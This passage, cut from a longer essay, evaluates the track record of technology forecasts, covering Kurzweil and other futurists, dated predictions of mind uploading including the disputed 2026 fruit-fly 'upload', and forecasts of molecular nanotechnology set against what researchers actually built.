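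Luu is right about what the pooled figure measures, but his alternative is too strict. If 85 percent of the volunteers rate a statement "true" and 15 percent rate it "false", its average is 1.6, which rounds to "weakly true". Rounding the averages moves disputed statements towards the middle from both ends of the scale, which is why only 30 percent of statements count as "false" when half the ratings did. Luu also objected that volunteers had chosen which questions to skip. That is a serious problem for the 2009 grading, where he counted only 506 ratings, about three per statement. It matters much less for 2019, because 24 of the 34 volunteers rated everything and the results barely changed when Armstrong excluded the four who had skipped around between questions.

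On either measure, false predictions for 2019 far outnumbered true ones. The fall from 42 to 24 percent also suggests that Kurzweil's predictions were less accurate twenty years ahead than ten. Different volunteers graded the two sets, so part of the fall may reflect stricter grading.

The volunteers gave the best average rating to the prediction that the human underclass would still be an issue. The next best was that people would try to protect their privacy with strong encryption but privacy would remain a major political concern. The volunteers agreed unanimously on only five statements, all of which they rated false. These concerned three-dimensional phone calls, convincing virtual presence, and simulated touch for medicine and sex. Luu found a similar pattern in his own list, where the correct predictions tended to be safe ones, such as continued economic growth and wide use of cochlear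 implants. He argues that Kurzweil shouldn't get extra credit for boldness when the bold predictions were the ones that failed. Armstrong gave Kurzweil more credit for the underclass prediction, since many people in 1999 expected more utopian changes.

Some of the predictions graded as misses may have been too early rather than wrong. Luu graded the 2019 prediction of programs that create pictures and music as a miss, but such programs were in wide use a few years later. Armstrong suggested grading the 2019 predictions again in 2029, in case Kurzweil is consistently ten years too optimistic, and in 2039, in case everything takes twice as long as he expects. The score will probably rise in any case, because most of the predictions would stay true once they came true. To test either idea, a grader would have to record when each technology arrived and check whether the delays cluster around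 ten years.

Kurzweil has postponed at least one of his predictions. In 2001 he wrote that within ten years medicine would be adding more than a year to life expectancy every year, so people's remaining years would stop shrinking. Luu reports that by 2016 Kurzweil had moved the date to 2029, eighteen years after the original deadline. Kurzweil had started from the claim that life expectancy was already rising by almost half a year annually, but Luu puts the actual figure at 0.2 years in the United States and 0.3 worldwide.

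### Other futurists

Kurzweil's score is not unusual among the futurists Luu graded. To avoid choosing famous failures, Luu started from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists and looked for predictions old enough to judge. Only two besides Kurzweil had made enough clear predictions for Luu to calculate a percentage. The physicist Michio Kaku scored 3 percent on the first part of his 1997 book *Visions*, and the business speaker Patrick Dixon scored 10 percent on *Futurewise* (1998). The others wrote too vaguely or too far ahead to be given a percentage, but hardly any of their predictions that Luu could check were correct.

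Their mistakes suggest that extending steady trends does not always produce good forecasts. In 1970 the writer Alvin Toffler invited readers to extrapolate the speed of travel, which had risen from 100 miles an hour in the 1880s to 18,000 in orbit, but airliners today fly no faster than they did in 1970. Dixon was roughly right that phone lines were getting cheaper, but he wrongly predicted that homes would have a great many of them by 2005, even though he also expected mobile phones to spread.

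The physicist Gerard O'Neill studied earlier futurists' mistakes and noticed that they had underestimated how quickly spaceflight would develop. To correct for this, he predicted in 1981 that many space colonies would exist by about 2010, with many more under construction every year. Past errors are a poor guide to the direction of future ones if the conditions behind them have changed, and spaceflight later lost the level of government funding it had in the 1960s.

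Luu also looked at people with better records. The programmer Steve Yegge scored about 50 percent on nine predictions about computing, mostly five to ten years ahead. The economist Bryan Caplan reports winning all 23 of his public bets. Luu also praises internal memos that Microsoft's leaders wrote in the 1990s, though these can't be scored the same way because they gave no dates. He concludes that good forecasters know their subject deeply and learn from their mistakes, while the futurists applied one or two big ideas to subjects they barely understood.

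The comparison can't establish that. Luu picked the successful forecasters from memory because he already thought they had been right. Yegge was looking only a few years ahead, and Caplan mostly bets against dramatic change, which can produce a nearly perfect record without ever identifying a new technology before it arrives. Caplan was also lucky. He bet that no large country would leave the European Union before 2020, and Britain left a month after the deadline.

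### Whether the record "seems fine"

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, took a more favourable view in *The track record of futurists seems fine* (2022). He was responding to the worry that long-range AI forecasts are bound to fail because earlier futurists' forecasts did. The research group Arb graded predictions by three science fiction writers, Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. Most of the predictions looked at least thirty years ahead, and many looked more than fifty. Asimov and Clarke each got about half right, and Heinlein closer to 35 percent. Karnofsky found Asimov's record the most impressive because his correct predictions seemed far from obvious. In 1964, for example, Asimov predicted that people would use their phone screens to see callers, study documents and read passages from books.

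Karnofsky also rates Kurzweil's record between "mediocre" and "fine". He thinks comparing any of these predictions with current AI forecasts is unfair, because the older ones were casual and gave no probabilities, while recent forecasters have put much more work into weighing evidence. He argues that if casual forecasts did reasonably well, careful ones should do better.

Luu disputes both the scores and the inference. Arb sorted predictions into clearly right, clearly wrong, and a middle group of ambiguous cases and near misses. Karnofsky left the whole middle group out of his percentages, while Luu would leave out only the ambiguous cases and count near misses as wrong. For example, if 40 predictions were right, 40 were wrong and 20 were near misses, Karnofsky's method would give 50 percent and Luu's would give 40 percent. Luu also objects that Arb gave full credit for statements that something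 "may well" happen and for predictions that an existing trend would continue. He acknowledges that even with near misses counted as wrong, the three writers score much higher than the futurists he himself graded.

Luu argues that stating probabilities doesn't make a forecast careful if the numbers behind them are guesses. His example is an AI forecast that depends heavily on how fast computing gets cheaper, a rate he thinks the forecasters had little basis for estimating.

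Karnofsky's evidence counts against dismissing every long-range forecast, because fifty-year predictions from fiction writers could easily have been worthless and these were not. But it gives little reason to trust anyone's dates. Arb noted that the predictions were usually vague and that almost none specified what level a technology would reach by what year. The three writers were often right about what people would eventually build, and Muehlhauser also thought futurists did best at predicting this.

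### The Extropians' estimates from 1995

The Extropians were an online group of libertarians and technological optimists active in the 1990s. In 1995, Drexler, the computer scientist Nick Szabo and five other members gave their best estimates of when various advances would arrive, including indefinite lifespans and self-reproducing machines that would consume asteroids. *A Double Feature on The Extropians* (Tabarrok, 2023) introduces a retrospective that grades these predictions.

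Drexler reportedly came last of the seven. He expected that by 2026 there would be molecular assemblers and uploaded minds, doctors would be able to revive people frozen after death, and a substantial part of the economy would be in space. None of this has happened. He did better on computing. In *Engines of Creation*, his 1986 book about assemblers, he predicted a worldwide system of linked documents three years before Tim Berners-Lee proposed the World Wide Web.

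## Mind uploading forecasts and what happened

Drexler expected uploaded minds to exist by 2026, which was far too early. Nobody has emulated even the brain of the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has about 300 nerve cells. Other well-known uploading forecasts are harder to score, because some gave a date only for the computer an upload would need, and others gave dates that are still in the future.

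### Forecasts from 1988 to 2009

The roboticist Hans Moravec made uploading famous with his 1988 book *Mind Children*. In *After Life* (1989), an article adapted from the book, he imagined a robot surgeon operating on a patient who stays awake. The surgeon scans the top layer of the brain, writes a program that imitates it, and lets the patient switch between the tissue and the program to check that nothing feels different. The surgeon then removes the layer and repeats the process until the skull is empty and the mind is running on a computer.

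Moravec gave a date only for the computer, not for this operation. He started from the retina, whose million output fibres each deliver about ten results per second. A computer needed at least 100 instructions to produce one result, so matching the retina would take a billion instructions per second. The brain has 1,000 times as many nerve cells as the retina and 100,000 times its volume. Moravec multiplied by 10,000 as a compromise, which gave 10 trillion instructions per second for the whole brain. Computing had been getting 1,000 times cheaper every twenty years, so he expected a supercomputer to reach that speed in a little over twenty years and a personal computer in forty.

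The supercomputers arrived earlier than forecast. Moravec noted in *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004) that several had already passed 10 trillion calculations per second, including one Virginia Tech built from 1,100 Macintosh computers for about six million dollars. By then he had raised his estimate for the brain to 100 trillion, but in 2008 the fastest supercomputer exceeded that more than tenfold. These computers did not lead to an upload. Moravec had estimated the computing power needed to do the brain's job with efficient programs, but copying a particular brain cell by cell takes far more computing power and also requires a scan.

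In the magazine Extropy (1994), the economist Robin Hanson argued, without forecasting dates, that uploads might arrive before human-level AI. Programmers can move software to a new kind of computer without understanding how the software works, as long as they understand the language it is written in. Similarly, researchers who could model each small part of a brain could copy the whole brain without knowing how it produces intelligence. Uploads would therefore arrive first if designing intelligence from scratch turned out to be extremely hard.

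In 2000 supporters of the Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that promotes nanotechnology, bet on mind uploading in a small market that Hanson helped to run. *Idea Futures Activity at the 2000 Senior Associates Gathering* (2000) reports odds of 52–55 percent that the first intelligence in a computer would be an upload, and 20–60 percent that an upload would happen before 2030. The lower number in each range is the highest price anyone was offering for a coupon that would pay 100 if the claim came true, and the higher number is the lowest price at which anyone would sell one. We therefore can't infer much about what the traders believed from a range as wide as 20–60 percent. If no upload arrives before 2030, the Brier score for that forecast could be anywhere from 0.04 to 0.36, depending on which end of the range is used. The claim that an upload would come first already looks false, because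 language models do much work that most people would call intelligent, and nobody made them by scanning a brain.

After holding a workshop in Oxford, Sandberg and Bostrom wrote a detailed technical plan, *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008). The computing power an emulation needs depends on how finely it must copy the brain, so they set out eleven levels of detail, from large functional modules down to quantum effects. Most people at the workshop thought something between levels 4 and 6 would be enough. For each level, Sandberg and Bostrom estimated the earliest year in which $1 million would buy enough computing power to emulate a human brain at normal speed. They used a fast trend from supercomputers and a slower one from ordinary computers.

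| Level | What the model tracks | Operations per second | Earliest year, fast trend | Earliest year, slow trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | The firing of each nerve cell and the state of its connections | 10¹⁸ | 2019 | 2042 |
| 5 | Also the voltages and currents in each part of the cell | 10²² | 2033 | 2068 |
| 6 | Also the concentrations of chemicals in each part | 10²⁵ | 2044 | 2087 |

With $1 billion, a project could have the hardware 11 years sooner on the fast trend and 19 years sooner on the slow one. For level 5, that means 2022 or 2049. Both dates fit the paper's conclusion that human emulation should be possible before mid-century if level 5 is detailed enough.

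The slow trend has held up well so far. It implied that $1 billion would buy enough computing power for level 4 by about 2023, while the fast trend implied 2008. In 2022, Frontier, which cost around $600 million, became the first supercomputer to exceed 10¹⁸ operations per second on the standard benchmark.

But these dates cover only the hardware. Sandberg and Bostrom expected computing power and money for large scanning facilities to be the limiting factors in emulation. They saw no obstacle to trying to emulate an invertebrate straight away.

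Henry Markram, a neuroscientist who ran the Blue Brain Project in Switzerland, gave the boldest date. His project had simulated parts of a rat's brain, and in July 2009 he told the TED Global conference that simulating a human brain was possible too and that "we can do it in 10 years". He added that if the project succeeded, it would send a hologram to give a talk at TED, as Fildes reported in *Artificial brain '10 years away'*. But when the IBM researcher Dharmendra Modha announced a simulated cat brain that November, Markram attacked the claim in an open letter to IBM, according to Scientific American's *When Will We Be Able to Build Brains Like Ours?*. Markram's own forecast was for 2019, so it is already off by at least seven years.

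### Sandberg's simulation of arrival dates

Sandberg later tried to turn the roadmap into a probability distribution. Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, assumed that uploading needs three things: enough computing power, a way to scan a whole human brain, and enough neuroscience to turn the scan into a working model. His program generated 100,000 imaginary futures, each in the same way:

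1. It picks a level of detail at random, centred on roughly level 5. This determines the computing power the emulation needs, *C*.
2. It picks a budget, *B*, between $1 million and $1 billion, with $1–10 million as likely as $100 million–$1 billion.
3. It draws a curve, *M*(*t*), for the computing power that a dollar buys in year *t*, by fitting an S-shaped curve to a random sample of historical data. The hardware is ready in the first year when *M*(*t*) × *B* reaches *C*.
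4. It picks a year within the next 30 in which somebody starts to develop scanning on the scale of whole brains.
5. It adds the time until scanning works, which averages about ten years with a standard deviation of ten.
6. It adds a separate time, also counted from the start of research, until neuroscientists can interpret the scans. Sandberg thought this was the hardest part to estimate and gave it a standard deviation of 30 years.
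7. Uploading arrives when the last of the three is ready: *T* = max(*T*hardware, *T*scanning, *T*neuroscience).

If the hardware is ready in 2045, scanning in 2042 and the neuroscience in 2061, uploading arrives in 2061, when the last of the three is ready. Taking the latest date makes the forecast later than a forecast for any one part. If each part independently had an even chance of being ready by 2060, the chance that all three would be ready by then would be one in eight.

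The results depend heavily on the curve for computing power. Sandberg's first version used data that the economist William Nordhaus collected, and version 1.2 switched to another dataset. He also tried a plain exponential curve, which never levels off.

| Curve for computing power | 25% chance by | 50% chance by | 75% chance by | Futures in which hardware is never good enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
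| S-shaped, Nordhaus data | 2047 | 2059 | 2074 | 51% |
| S-shaped, version 1.2 data | 2053 | 2064 | 2080 | 20% |
| Exponential | 2101 | 2115 | 2129 | None |

The dates in the table apply only if uploading ever arrives. With the Nordhaus data, uploading arrives in 49 percent of futures, and in half of those it arrives by 2059, so the overall chance by 2059 is about 25 percent. In version 1.2, the overall chance by 2064 is about 40 percent. Sandberg warned against treating the share of failures as a serious estimate.

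Hanson objected to these failures on his blog, Overcoming Bias. With an S-shaped curve, the cost of computing falls to a permanent floor, which it nearly reached by about 2040 in Sandberg's first version. Hanson could believe that progress would slow down, but he found it wildly implausible that computing would stop getting cheaper forever while it still cost far more than biological computing. Sandberg had also capped the budget at $1 billion forever, which seemed to Hanson to imply that the economy would stop growing.

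He was right that the floor makes no economic sense over centuries, but removing it from Sandberg's model makes the median date for uploading about fifty years later, because the exponential curve follows the long-run trend and misses the faster progress after 2000. Fitting the exponential only to recent data could give an earlier date, though Sandberg pointed out that choosing where to start the curve allows almost any answer. He described his model as in many ways just a combination of his own guesses.

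It is too early to score the dates, since the model gave almost no chance of an upload before 2030. Its estimates of which part would be ready last are more informative. In version 1.2, hardware came last in 56 percent of futures, neuroscience in 35 percent and scanning in 8 percent. With the older data, neuroscience came last in 51 percent. Events so far look more like the neuroscience-limited futures, because researchers can already run enormous networks of simulated cells but don't know how to make them behave like a real brain.

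### Wiring diagrams and models so far

Researchers completed the first connectome, a full wiring diagram of a nervous system, for a worm in 1986. They have since completed connectomes for nine more worms and two fruit flies (Schons, *Building Brains on a Computer*, 2026). A fruit fly's brain has about 140,000 nerve cells and 50 million connections. A young zebrafish may be next. A team has scanned its brain and is checking the computer's tracing by hand. Nobody has a connectome for a whole mouse, which has about 70 million nerve cells, but the US National Institutes of Health is funding a project to scan about one thirtieth of a mouse brain by 2028.

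Costs have also fallen a long way. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the first worm connectome cost $16,500 per nerve cell and recent zebrafish projects about $100. Schons calculates that the cost would have to fall to about one cent per nerve cell for a human connectome to cost $1 billion.

The models that run on computers are much less complete:

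- **Worm:** Models with simulated bodies reproduce specific behaviours. Researchers still lack recordings of the whole nervous system to check them against.
- **Fly:** In 2024 Philip Shiu's team at Berkeley published a model of the whole brain. Each simulated cell adds up its incoming signals, gradually loses charge, and fires when it reaches a threshold. When the team fed in a signal for sugar, the activity roughly matched recordings from real flies, but most of the simulated brain was silent.
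- **Mouse:** There are only models of regions, such as a column of visual cortex with 230,000 cells.
- **Human:** In 2024 a team at Fudan University in China ran 86 billion simulated cells on 14,000 graphics processors. Five minutes of brain activity took about ten hours.

The Fudan model has as many cells as a human brain, but it isn't an emulation of one. The team had no human connectome, so they extrapolated the wiring from an MRI scan of one author's brain, which is far too coarse to show individual cells. They also gave each cell only about 600 connections, a fifth to a tenth of the real number. Even if we generously count the model as the artificial brain Markram promised, it came five years late.

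### The fruit fly of March 2026

In March 2026 Michael Andregg, who runs the startup Eon Systems, announced on X, "We've uploaded a fruit fly". A video showed, next to a display of flickering brain cells, a virtual fly walking towards food, stopping to clean itself and then eating.

Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) gives a more modest account. The company connected Shiu's brain model to NeuroMechFly, a simulated body that other researchers had built. When the virtual fly touches sugar or gathers dust, the program activates the matching sensory cells and runs the brain model for 15 milliseconds. It then converts the activity of a few chosen output cells into commands such as "turn" or "groom". The body carries these out, which changes what the fly senses, and the cycle repeats.

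Critics mainly object that the body produces most of the behaviour. In a real fly, about 15,000 cells in the ventral nerve cord, the insect's version of a spinal cord, turn such commands into leg movements. Eon's model omits these cells and relies on controllers already trained to walk by imitating real flies. *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* argues that the video would look much the same if the brain were replaced by a short script that made the fly groom if there is dust, eat if there is sugar, and otherwise walk. The Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* adds that such a body could turn even random signals into what looks like fly behaviour. The foundation, which wants brain emulation to succeed and worries about the field's credibility, proposes judging an emulation by whether its cells fire in the same patterns as a living fly's.

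Eon had conceded most of this. It had said that the activity in the visual system was "somewhat 'decorative'", that the team had chosen some of the links between brain and body by hand, and that the model largely left out learning, hormones and internal states such as hunger. In Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?*, Andregg said the team couldn't trace the actual motor neurons because the wiring data covered only the brain. But he defended the word "upload", arguing that uploading comes in degrees. His critics replied that, by this standard, Shiu's model was already a partial upload before Eon used it.

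The critics are right that Eon hadn't uploaded a fly. An emulation has to behave like the original for the same internal reasons, and Eon's video can't show this because the fly would look much the same with a different brain inside. The company did build a useful working loop between a brain model and a body.

### The milestones of 2008

Sandberg and Bostrom listed the steps they thought would lead to a human emulation. They didn't date the steps, so we can't calculate timing errors, but we can say roughly which ones researchers have reached.

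| Milestone | Reached by 2026? |
|---|---|
| Computers able to run the model | Yes for insects, on a single graphics processor; only slowly and in simplified form for humans |
| A realistic simulated body | Largely, for the fly |
| A simulated organism with brain, body and surroundings, built from general data about its species | Partly; worm and fly models reproduce a few behaviours |
| Knowing what level of detail is necessary | No |
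| Working out what cells do from a scan alone | No |
| A full inventory of a nervous system, including how its cells behave electrically | No; only the wiring, for worms and flies |
| An automatic process from tissue sample to model | No; people still have to check the tracing |
| Emulation of a worm, an insect, a mouse or a human | No |

The first three involve engineering with other uses, and computer makers would have built faster processors even if they had no interest in brains. The fourth matters most for forecasts, because estimates of the computing power needed will differ by a factor of ten million as long as nobody knows whether level 4 is enough or level 6 is necessary.

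### What neuroscientists expect now

The best evidence on expert opinion comes from a survey of 312 neuroscientists in late 2024. For *What are memories made of?*, Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2025) invited people who had published on the physical basis of memory and people with abstracts at a large computational neuroscience conference. Respondents gave the years by which they were 10, 50 and 90 percent confident that somebody would have made "a whole brain emulation of at least one member" of each of three species.

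| Species | 10% confident (median) | 50% confident (median) | 90% confident (median) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | 2035 | 2045 | 2055 |
| Mouse | 2045 | 2065 | 2095 |
| Human | 2075 | 2125 | 2200 |

These dates are rough because respondents had to choose from a list that jumped from 2095 to 2125 and then to 2150, so a median of 2125 could hide real differences of a decade or more. Only about 8 percent of the people who received the invitation replied, and roughly a quarter of those didn't finish. Everyone was eventually offered $20 or $75, but people who find uploading silly may still have ignored the invitation. If so, neuroscientists as a whole may expect uploading even later.

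Schons is much more optimistic. He thinks an accurate emulation of a brain with fewer than a million cells, such as a fly's, could arrive within three to eight years, a mouse's in the 2030s, and a human's by the late 2040s. The human emulation would cost tens of billions of dollars, and he says it could arrive 20 to 50 years later. Even with 50 extra years, his date would fall before the survey's median. The Allen Institute, a research organisation in Seattle, also wrote in May 2026 that human emulation was likely a few decades away. Its article describes the 2025 report that Schons led and one of the institute's scientists co-wrote, so this isn't an independent estimate.

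The forecasts differ partly because they define emulation differently. The survey defined an emulation as a digital brain whose behaviour would be "indistinguishable from the biological version on which it was based". Schons expects the first human emulation to combine data from many brains, without any particular person's memories or personality, which is easier and isn't what most people mean by uploading. He also called his budgets and timelines optimistic and made them conditional on success with a small brain first. If nobody has emulated a fly or a young zebrafish by 2034, his forecast for the easiest step will have been wrong.

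### Dates within the forecaster's lifetime

Unlike most technologies, uploading might let people avoid dying. Pattie Maes, a researcher at the MIT Media Lab, suspected that this appeal was affecting the forecasts. For a talk in 1993, she collected as many public predictions of uploading as she could find and compared each date with the year the forecaster would turn seventy. In a passage in Futility Closet's *Lifeboats for All*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who was in the audience, recalled that the years matched for every forecaster.

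The technology writer Kevin Kelly later proposed a general "Maes-Garreau law", also named after the journalist Joel Garreau: most of the favourable predictions people make about future technology fall within their own lifetimes. Maes hadn't kept her data, so for The Technium's *The Maes-Garreau Point* Kelly gathered predictions of the Singularity, the moment when superhuman AI would transform the world. Even on the generous assumption that every forecaster lived to 100, only half of the predictions fell within the forecaster's lifetime, which is weak support for the law.

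A better test is whether older people predict shorter waits. If everyone expected a technology in the year they turned 70, a 30-year-old would predict a wait of 40 years and a 60-year-old would predict 10, and the correlation between age and waiting time would be −1. In a collection of predictions about human-level AI, AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* found a correlation of −0.017, practically zero. So hope of personal survival probably doesn't explain the dates people give for AI.

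AI Impacts acknowledges that uploading could still be different, because an upload might save the forecaster's life more directly than AI would. Nobody seems to have repeated Maes's comparison with data that others can check. Selection could also explain her pattern without wishful thinking, since someone who expects uploading in 2150 has little reason to announce it. The neuroscientists in the 2024 survey, whom the researchers contacted by email, gave a median date for uploading humans that almost none of them will live to see.

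### Where uploading stalled

Wishful thinking might explain why people forecast early dates, but the work stalled at the feasibility stage. Nobody has produced a working upload, so there has been nothing to validate, approve or sell.

Mind uploading is held back by a lack of data on what living brain cells do. A wiring diagram comes from dead tissue, so researchers have to record living brains to learn how each cell responds. The best recordings capture about half of a worm's nerve cells when it is held still and less than a third when it can crawl. The largest optical recordings cover about a million cells, 20 times per second. Recording a whole human brain 200 times per second would produce nearly a million times as much data, and most of the cells lie too deep for a microscope to reach. The alternative is to predict what a cell does from its shape and chemistry, which Zanichelli and colleagues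 call an unsolved problem. Wiring data and computing power have not been enough even for the worm. Researchers have had its wiring diagram for forty years, and computers could simulate 300 simplified cells in the 1980s.

A lack of money and people has probably also slowed brain emulation. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on it. Schons thinks emulating a first small brain would cost about $100 million, so some of the delay may be due to how little anyone has spent on it.

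Nothing suggests that a regulator caused any of the missed dates. Researchers need no official permission to publish a brain model, and the animal-research laws of the United States and the European Union don't cover worms or flies, which the field has worked on most. Rules may have slowed some of the work on mammals. Schons lists ethical concerns about human brain tissue among the constraints, and recording inside living people's brains would require implants, which need approval. But nobody has measured any such delays, and they can't explain why nobody has yet emulated a worm.

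In 1994, Hanson suggested that frozen cryonics patients might be among the first uploads if it were easier to get legal permission to dissect their brains. He also suggested that voters might demand a ban once uploads began competing with them for jobs. He thought that without a world government or strong international agreements, a ban would only delay uploading until another country developed it.

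## Molecular nanotechnology forecasts and what happened

People forecast molecular assemblers for the 2000s, 2010s and 2020s, and nobody has built one. Forecasts of uploaded minds have a similar record, but assembler forecasts are harder to grade fairly because researchers have reached some of the early steps and a large industry has grown up under the name "nanotechnology".

### Drexler's proposal

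In *Engines of Creation*, Drexler started from the fact that living cells are full of molecular machines, including ribosomes and the rotary motors bacteria use to swim. He expected engineers to learn to design new proteins and use them as the motors, bearings and moving parts of robot arms small enough to handle single molecules. Those arms would then build a second, more capable generation of machines.

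*Engines of Creation* describes a finished assembler that would work a bit like a factory robot. A tape would hold instructions, conveyors would bring in molecules, and an arm would move each piece into place, where it would bond on contact. In a passage that *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* reproduces, Drexler based his speed estimate on fast enzymes, which can process almost a million molecules per second. At a million atoms per second, an assembler made of a billion atoms could copy itself in about a quarter of an hour.

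Assemblers would have to copy themselves because one alone would be uselessly slow. A gram of carbon contains about 5 × 10²² atoms, so a single assembler would need 1.6 billion years to build a gram of material. But if assemblers doubled in number every 15 minutes, there would be a trillion after ten hours, and together they could build the gram in about 14 hours. Copying would also make the products cheap. MIT Technology Review's *It's a Small, Small, Small, Small World* gives the example of potatoes, which contain intricate molecular machinery but cost less than a dollar a pound because a potato can make more potatoes.

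People have argued about how much Drexler promised. He wrote that assemblers "will not be able to build everything that could exist", and *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* points out that the term "universal assembler" appears in his popular book only in a section heading. But he also wrote that assemblers would let engineers make "whatever can be designed", so readers had some reason to expect a nearly universal machine.

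### The dates

The investor Peter McCluskey wrote in *Drexler's Nanotech Forecast* (2022) that *Engines of Creation* predicted assemblers in 30 years, which would mean 2016. That is hard to reconcile with the book's chapter on forecasting, where Drexler argued that "Engineers cannot accurately predict when a technology will be developed", citing predictions of the space shuttle's first launch that were wrong by several years. He thought people could foresee what the laws of physics allow, but not how soon anyone would do it. Leonardo da Vinci, for example, drew workable ball bearings about three hundred years before anyone could make the parts precisely enough.

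The Foresight Institute, which grew out of the book, recalls that its circle was reluctant to give dates. It says that about the clearest statement of the first decade was Drexler's 1994 advice that people hoping to benefit from nanotechnology should plan on 20 years, while people worried about a competitor getting it first should plan on 10. Foresight would hardly have singled out this advice if the book had contained a firm date, so 2016 is a poor date to judge him by.

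The 1994 advice gives two dates, 2004 and 2014, but only 2014 is a fair test. Calling 20 years "conservative" for someone waiting for the benefits implies that assemblers would probably exist by then, and they are now at least 12 years late. Planning for a rival to succeed in 10 years is a precaution and doesn't imply that success by 2004 was likely.

Drexler was also far too optimistic about computers, though the trend he was extending was real. According to Elon University's database of old predictions, he told Wired in 1993 to expect "remarkable results around 2015", when devices would shrink to molecular size and a million 1993 supercomputers would fit in a pocket. The graphics chip in a 2015 phone could do a few hundred billion calculations per second, roughly as many as a few of the fastest supercomputers of 1993.

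Other forecasters gave similar dates. Kurzweil predicted in 2005 that advanced nanotechnology would most likely appear in 2025, and that by the late 2020s a product would cost only as much as downloading its design. In 2013 the science historian James Burke imagined kits for a home "nano-fabricator" spreading around the world from 2040, with everyone owning one by 2042.

Hanson was much more cautious in *My Critique Of Drexler*, also from 2013. He guessed that the world had come 10 to 30 percent of the way to full nanotechnology in the 27 years since Drexler's book, that progress had not sped up, and that one to three centuries remained. At a steady pace, 30 percent in 27 years leaves 63 years and 10 percent leaves 243, slightly less than his estimate. He noted that a wait of centuries was consistent with Drexler's basic conclusions, which are about what is possible.

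| Forecaster | Year made | What the forecast covers | Date | Years ahead | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drexler | 1994 | Nanotechnology, for people planning to benefit | 2014 | 20 | At least 12 years late |
| Wired panel (mean) | 1995 | Molecular assembler | 2011 | 16 | At least 15 years late |
| Drexler | 1995 | Molecular assemblers | By 2026 | 31 | Almost certain to fail |
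| Kurzweil | 2005 | Advanced nanotechnology | 2025 | 20 | At least 1 year late |
| Burke | 2013 | A nanofabricator for everyone | 2042 | 29 | Not yet due |
| Hanson | 2013 | Full nanotechnology | 2113–2313 | 100–300 | Not yet due |

Foresight wondered whether this technology always appears to be about 20 years away. The table partly supports this idea, although the forecasters defined nanotechnology differently and Foresight picked some of the forecasts because they were well known. Even before the assembler debate, a NASA scientist said on the radio in 1981 that engineers would be able to build ordinary-sized self-replicating robots within 20 years.

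### The Wired panel of 1995

In 1995 Wired asked five experts when somebody would build a molecular assembler. They answered 2000, 2005, 2010, 2015 and 2025, a mean of 2011. The panel is more useful than a single famous forecast because it shows how far experts disagreed. The earliest date came from Richard Smalley, a Rice University chemist who won a Nobel Prize in 1996 and later became Drexler's best-known critic.

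All five forecast dates have passed without an assembler as Drexler defined it. The forecasts were too early by at least 26, 21, 16, 11 and 1 years, with a median of at least 16 years.

However, Wired used a weaker definition of an assembler than Drexler did. If an assembler only had to be an artificial molecular machine that joins smaller molecules in a set order, one existed by 2013, when the chemist David Leigh and his team at Manchester published theirs. In it, a ring-shaped molecule travels along a molecular thread, picks up three amino acids in the order it meets them, and links them into a chain. The machine is far slower than a ribosome and can't copy itself.

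If Leigh's machine counts, the errors are +13, +8, +3, −2 and −12 years. The panel doesn't deserve much credit for the small average error of +2 years, because the average absolute error is 7.6 years and nobody reading the forecasts in 1995 would have pictured this machine.

The experts also predicted dates for a nanocomputer, cell repair, a commercial product and a nanotechnology law. Whether those predictions were right depends just as much on how a grader interprets the wording.

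| Event | On a demanding reading | On a generous reading |
|---|---|---|
| Nanocomputer | Not yet; nobody has built a computer from molecule-sized mechanical or electronic parts | 2010s; chips with some features less than 10 nanometres wide |
| Cell repair | Not yet; no machine enters cells and repairs general damage | 2023; British and American regulators approved a treatment that edits the DNA of patients' blood stem cells |
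| Commercial product | Not yet; no assembler has made anything to sell | Before 1995; sunscreens with very fine mineral particles |
| Nanotechnology law | Not yet; no major law deals specifically with assemblers | 2003; a US law organised and funded research |

A grader who accepts sunscreen as fulfilling a forecast credits the panel for a product that was already on sale when Wired asked the question. Under a stricter reading, three of the four events depend on the assembler or on similarly advanced technology, so the grader counts one failure several times.

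### What researchers did build

Some of the steps Drexler described did happen. In 1986, biochemists could design only protein chains of a few dozen amino acids, and they couldn't predict how a long natural chain would fold. Drexler argued correctly that designers didn't have to wait for a solution, because they could choose chains that fold predictably. In 2003, David Baker's laboratory made a protein with a shape unknown in nature, seventeen years before the AI program AlphaFold largely solved the prediction problem for natural proteins. Designed proteins have since been used in products, including a COVID-19 vaccine that South Korea approved in 2022.

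Chemists also learned to build with DNA. In 2006 Paul Rothemund of Caltech showed that about two hundred short strands could fold one long strand into almost any flat shape, such as a smiling face. Researchers have made boxes, hinges and simple walking devices this way. The strands bump around in water until they bind in the right places, so the method produces billions of copies at once without robot arms.

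Lipid nanoparticles, tiny fatty particles that carry genetic material into cells, have affected far more people. They reached patients in an approved medicine in 2018 and in COVID-19 vaccines in 2020. Manufacturers make them by mixing liquids, which is bulk technology by Drexler's definition because it handles atoms "in unruly herds". But they achieve part of what he wanted from molecular machines, which was medicine that works inside the cell.

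Drexler had described another, earlier case in which a forecaster foresaw an ability but was wrong about the machine that would provide it. The physicist Richard Feynman suggested in 1959 that tiny machines could carry out chemical synthesis, presumably including DNA synthesis, but biochemists learned to make DNA with chemical methods instead.

In an expert survey from the mid-2000s, too, the least ambitious forecast was the most accurate. According to Slashdot's *The Future of Nanobiotech Predicted* (2006), the experts expected sensors that detect a single molecule by 2015, directly constructed artificial organs by 2020, and nanomachines that diagnose and treat disease inside the body by 2025. The sensors arrived on time, but the organs did not. The nanomachines haven't arrived either, unless passive particles such as lipid bubbles count as machines.

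The closest thing to Drexler's arm is the scanning tunnelling microscope, which can move individual atoms with a needle that ends in a single atom. In 1989 IBM researchers used one to spell their company's name with 35 xenon atoms, which took most of a day. In 1999 researchers at Cornell used one to carry a carbon monoxide molecule to an iron atom and bond the two. Laboratories now use similar microscopes to place phosphorus atoms in silicon for experimental quantum computers, and an American company sells equipment that removes chosen hydrogen atoms from a silicon surface.

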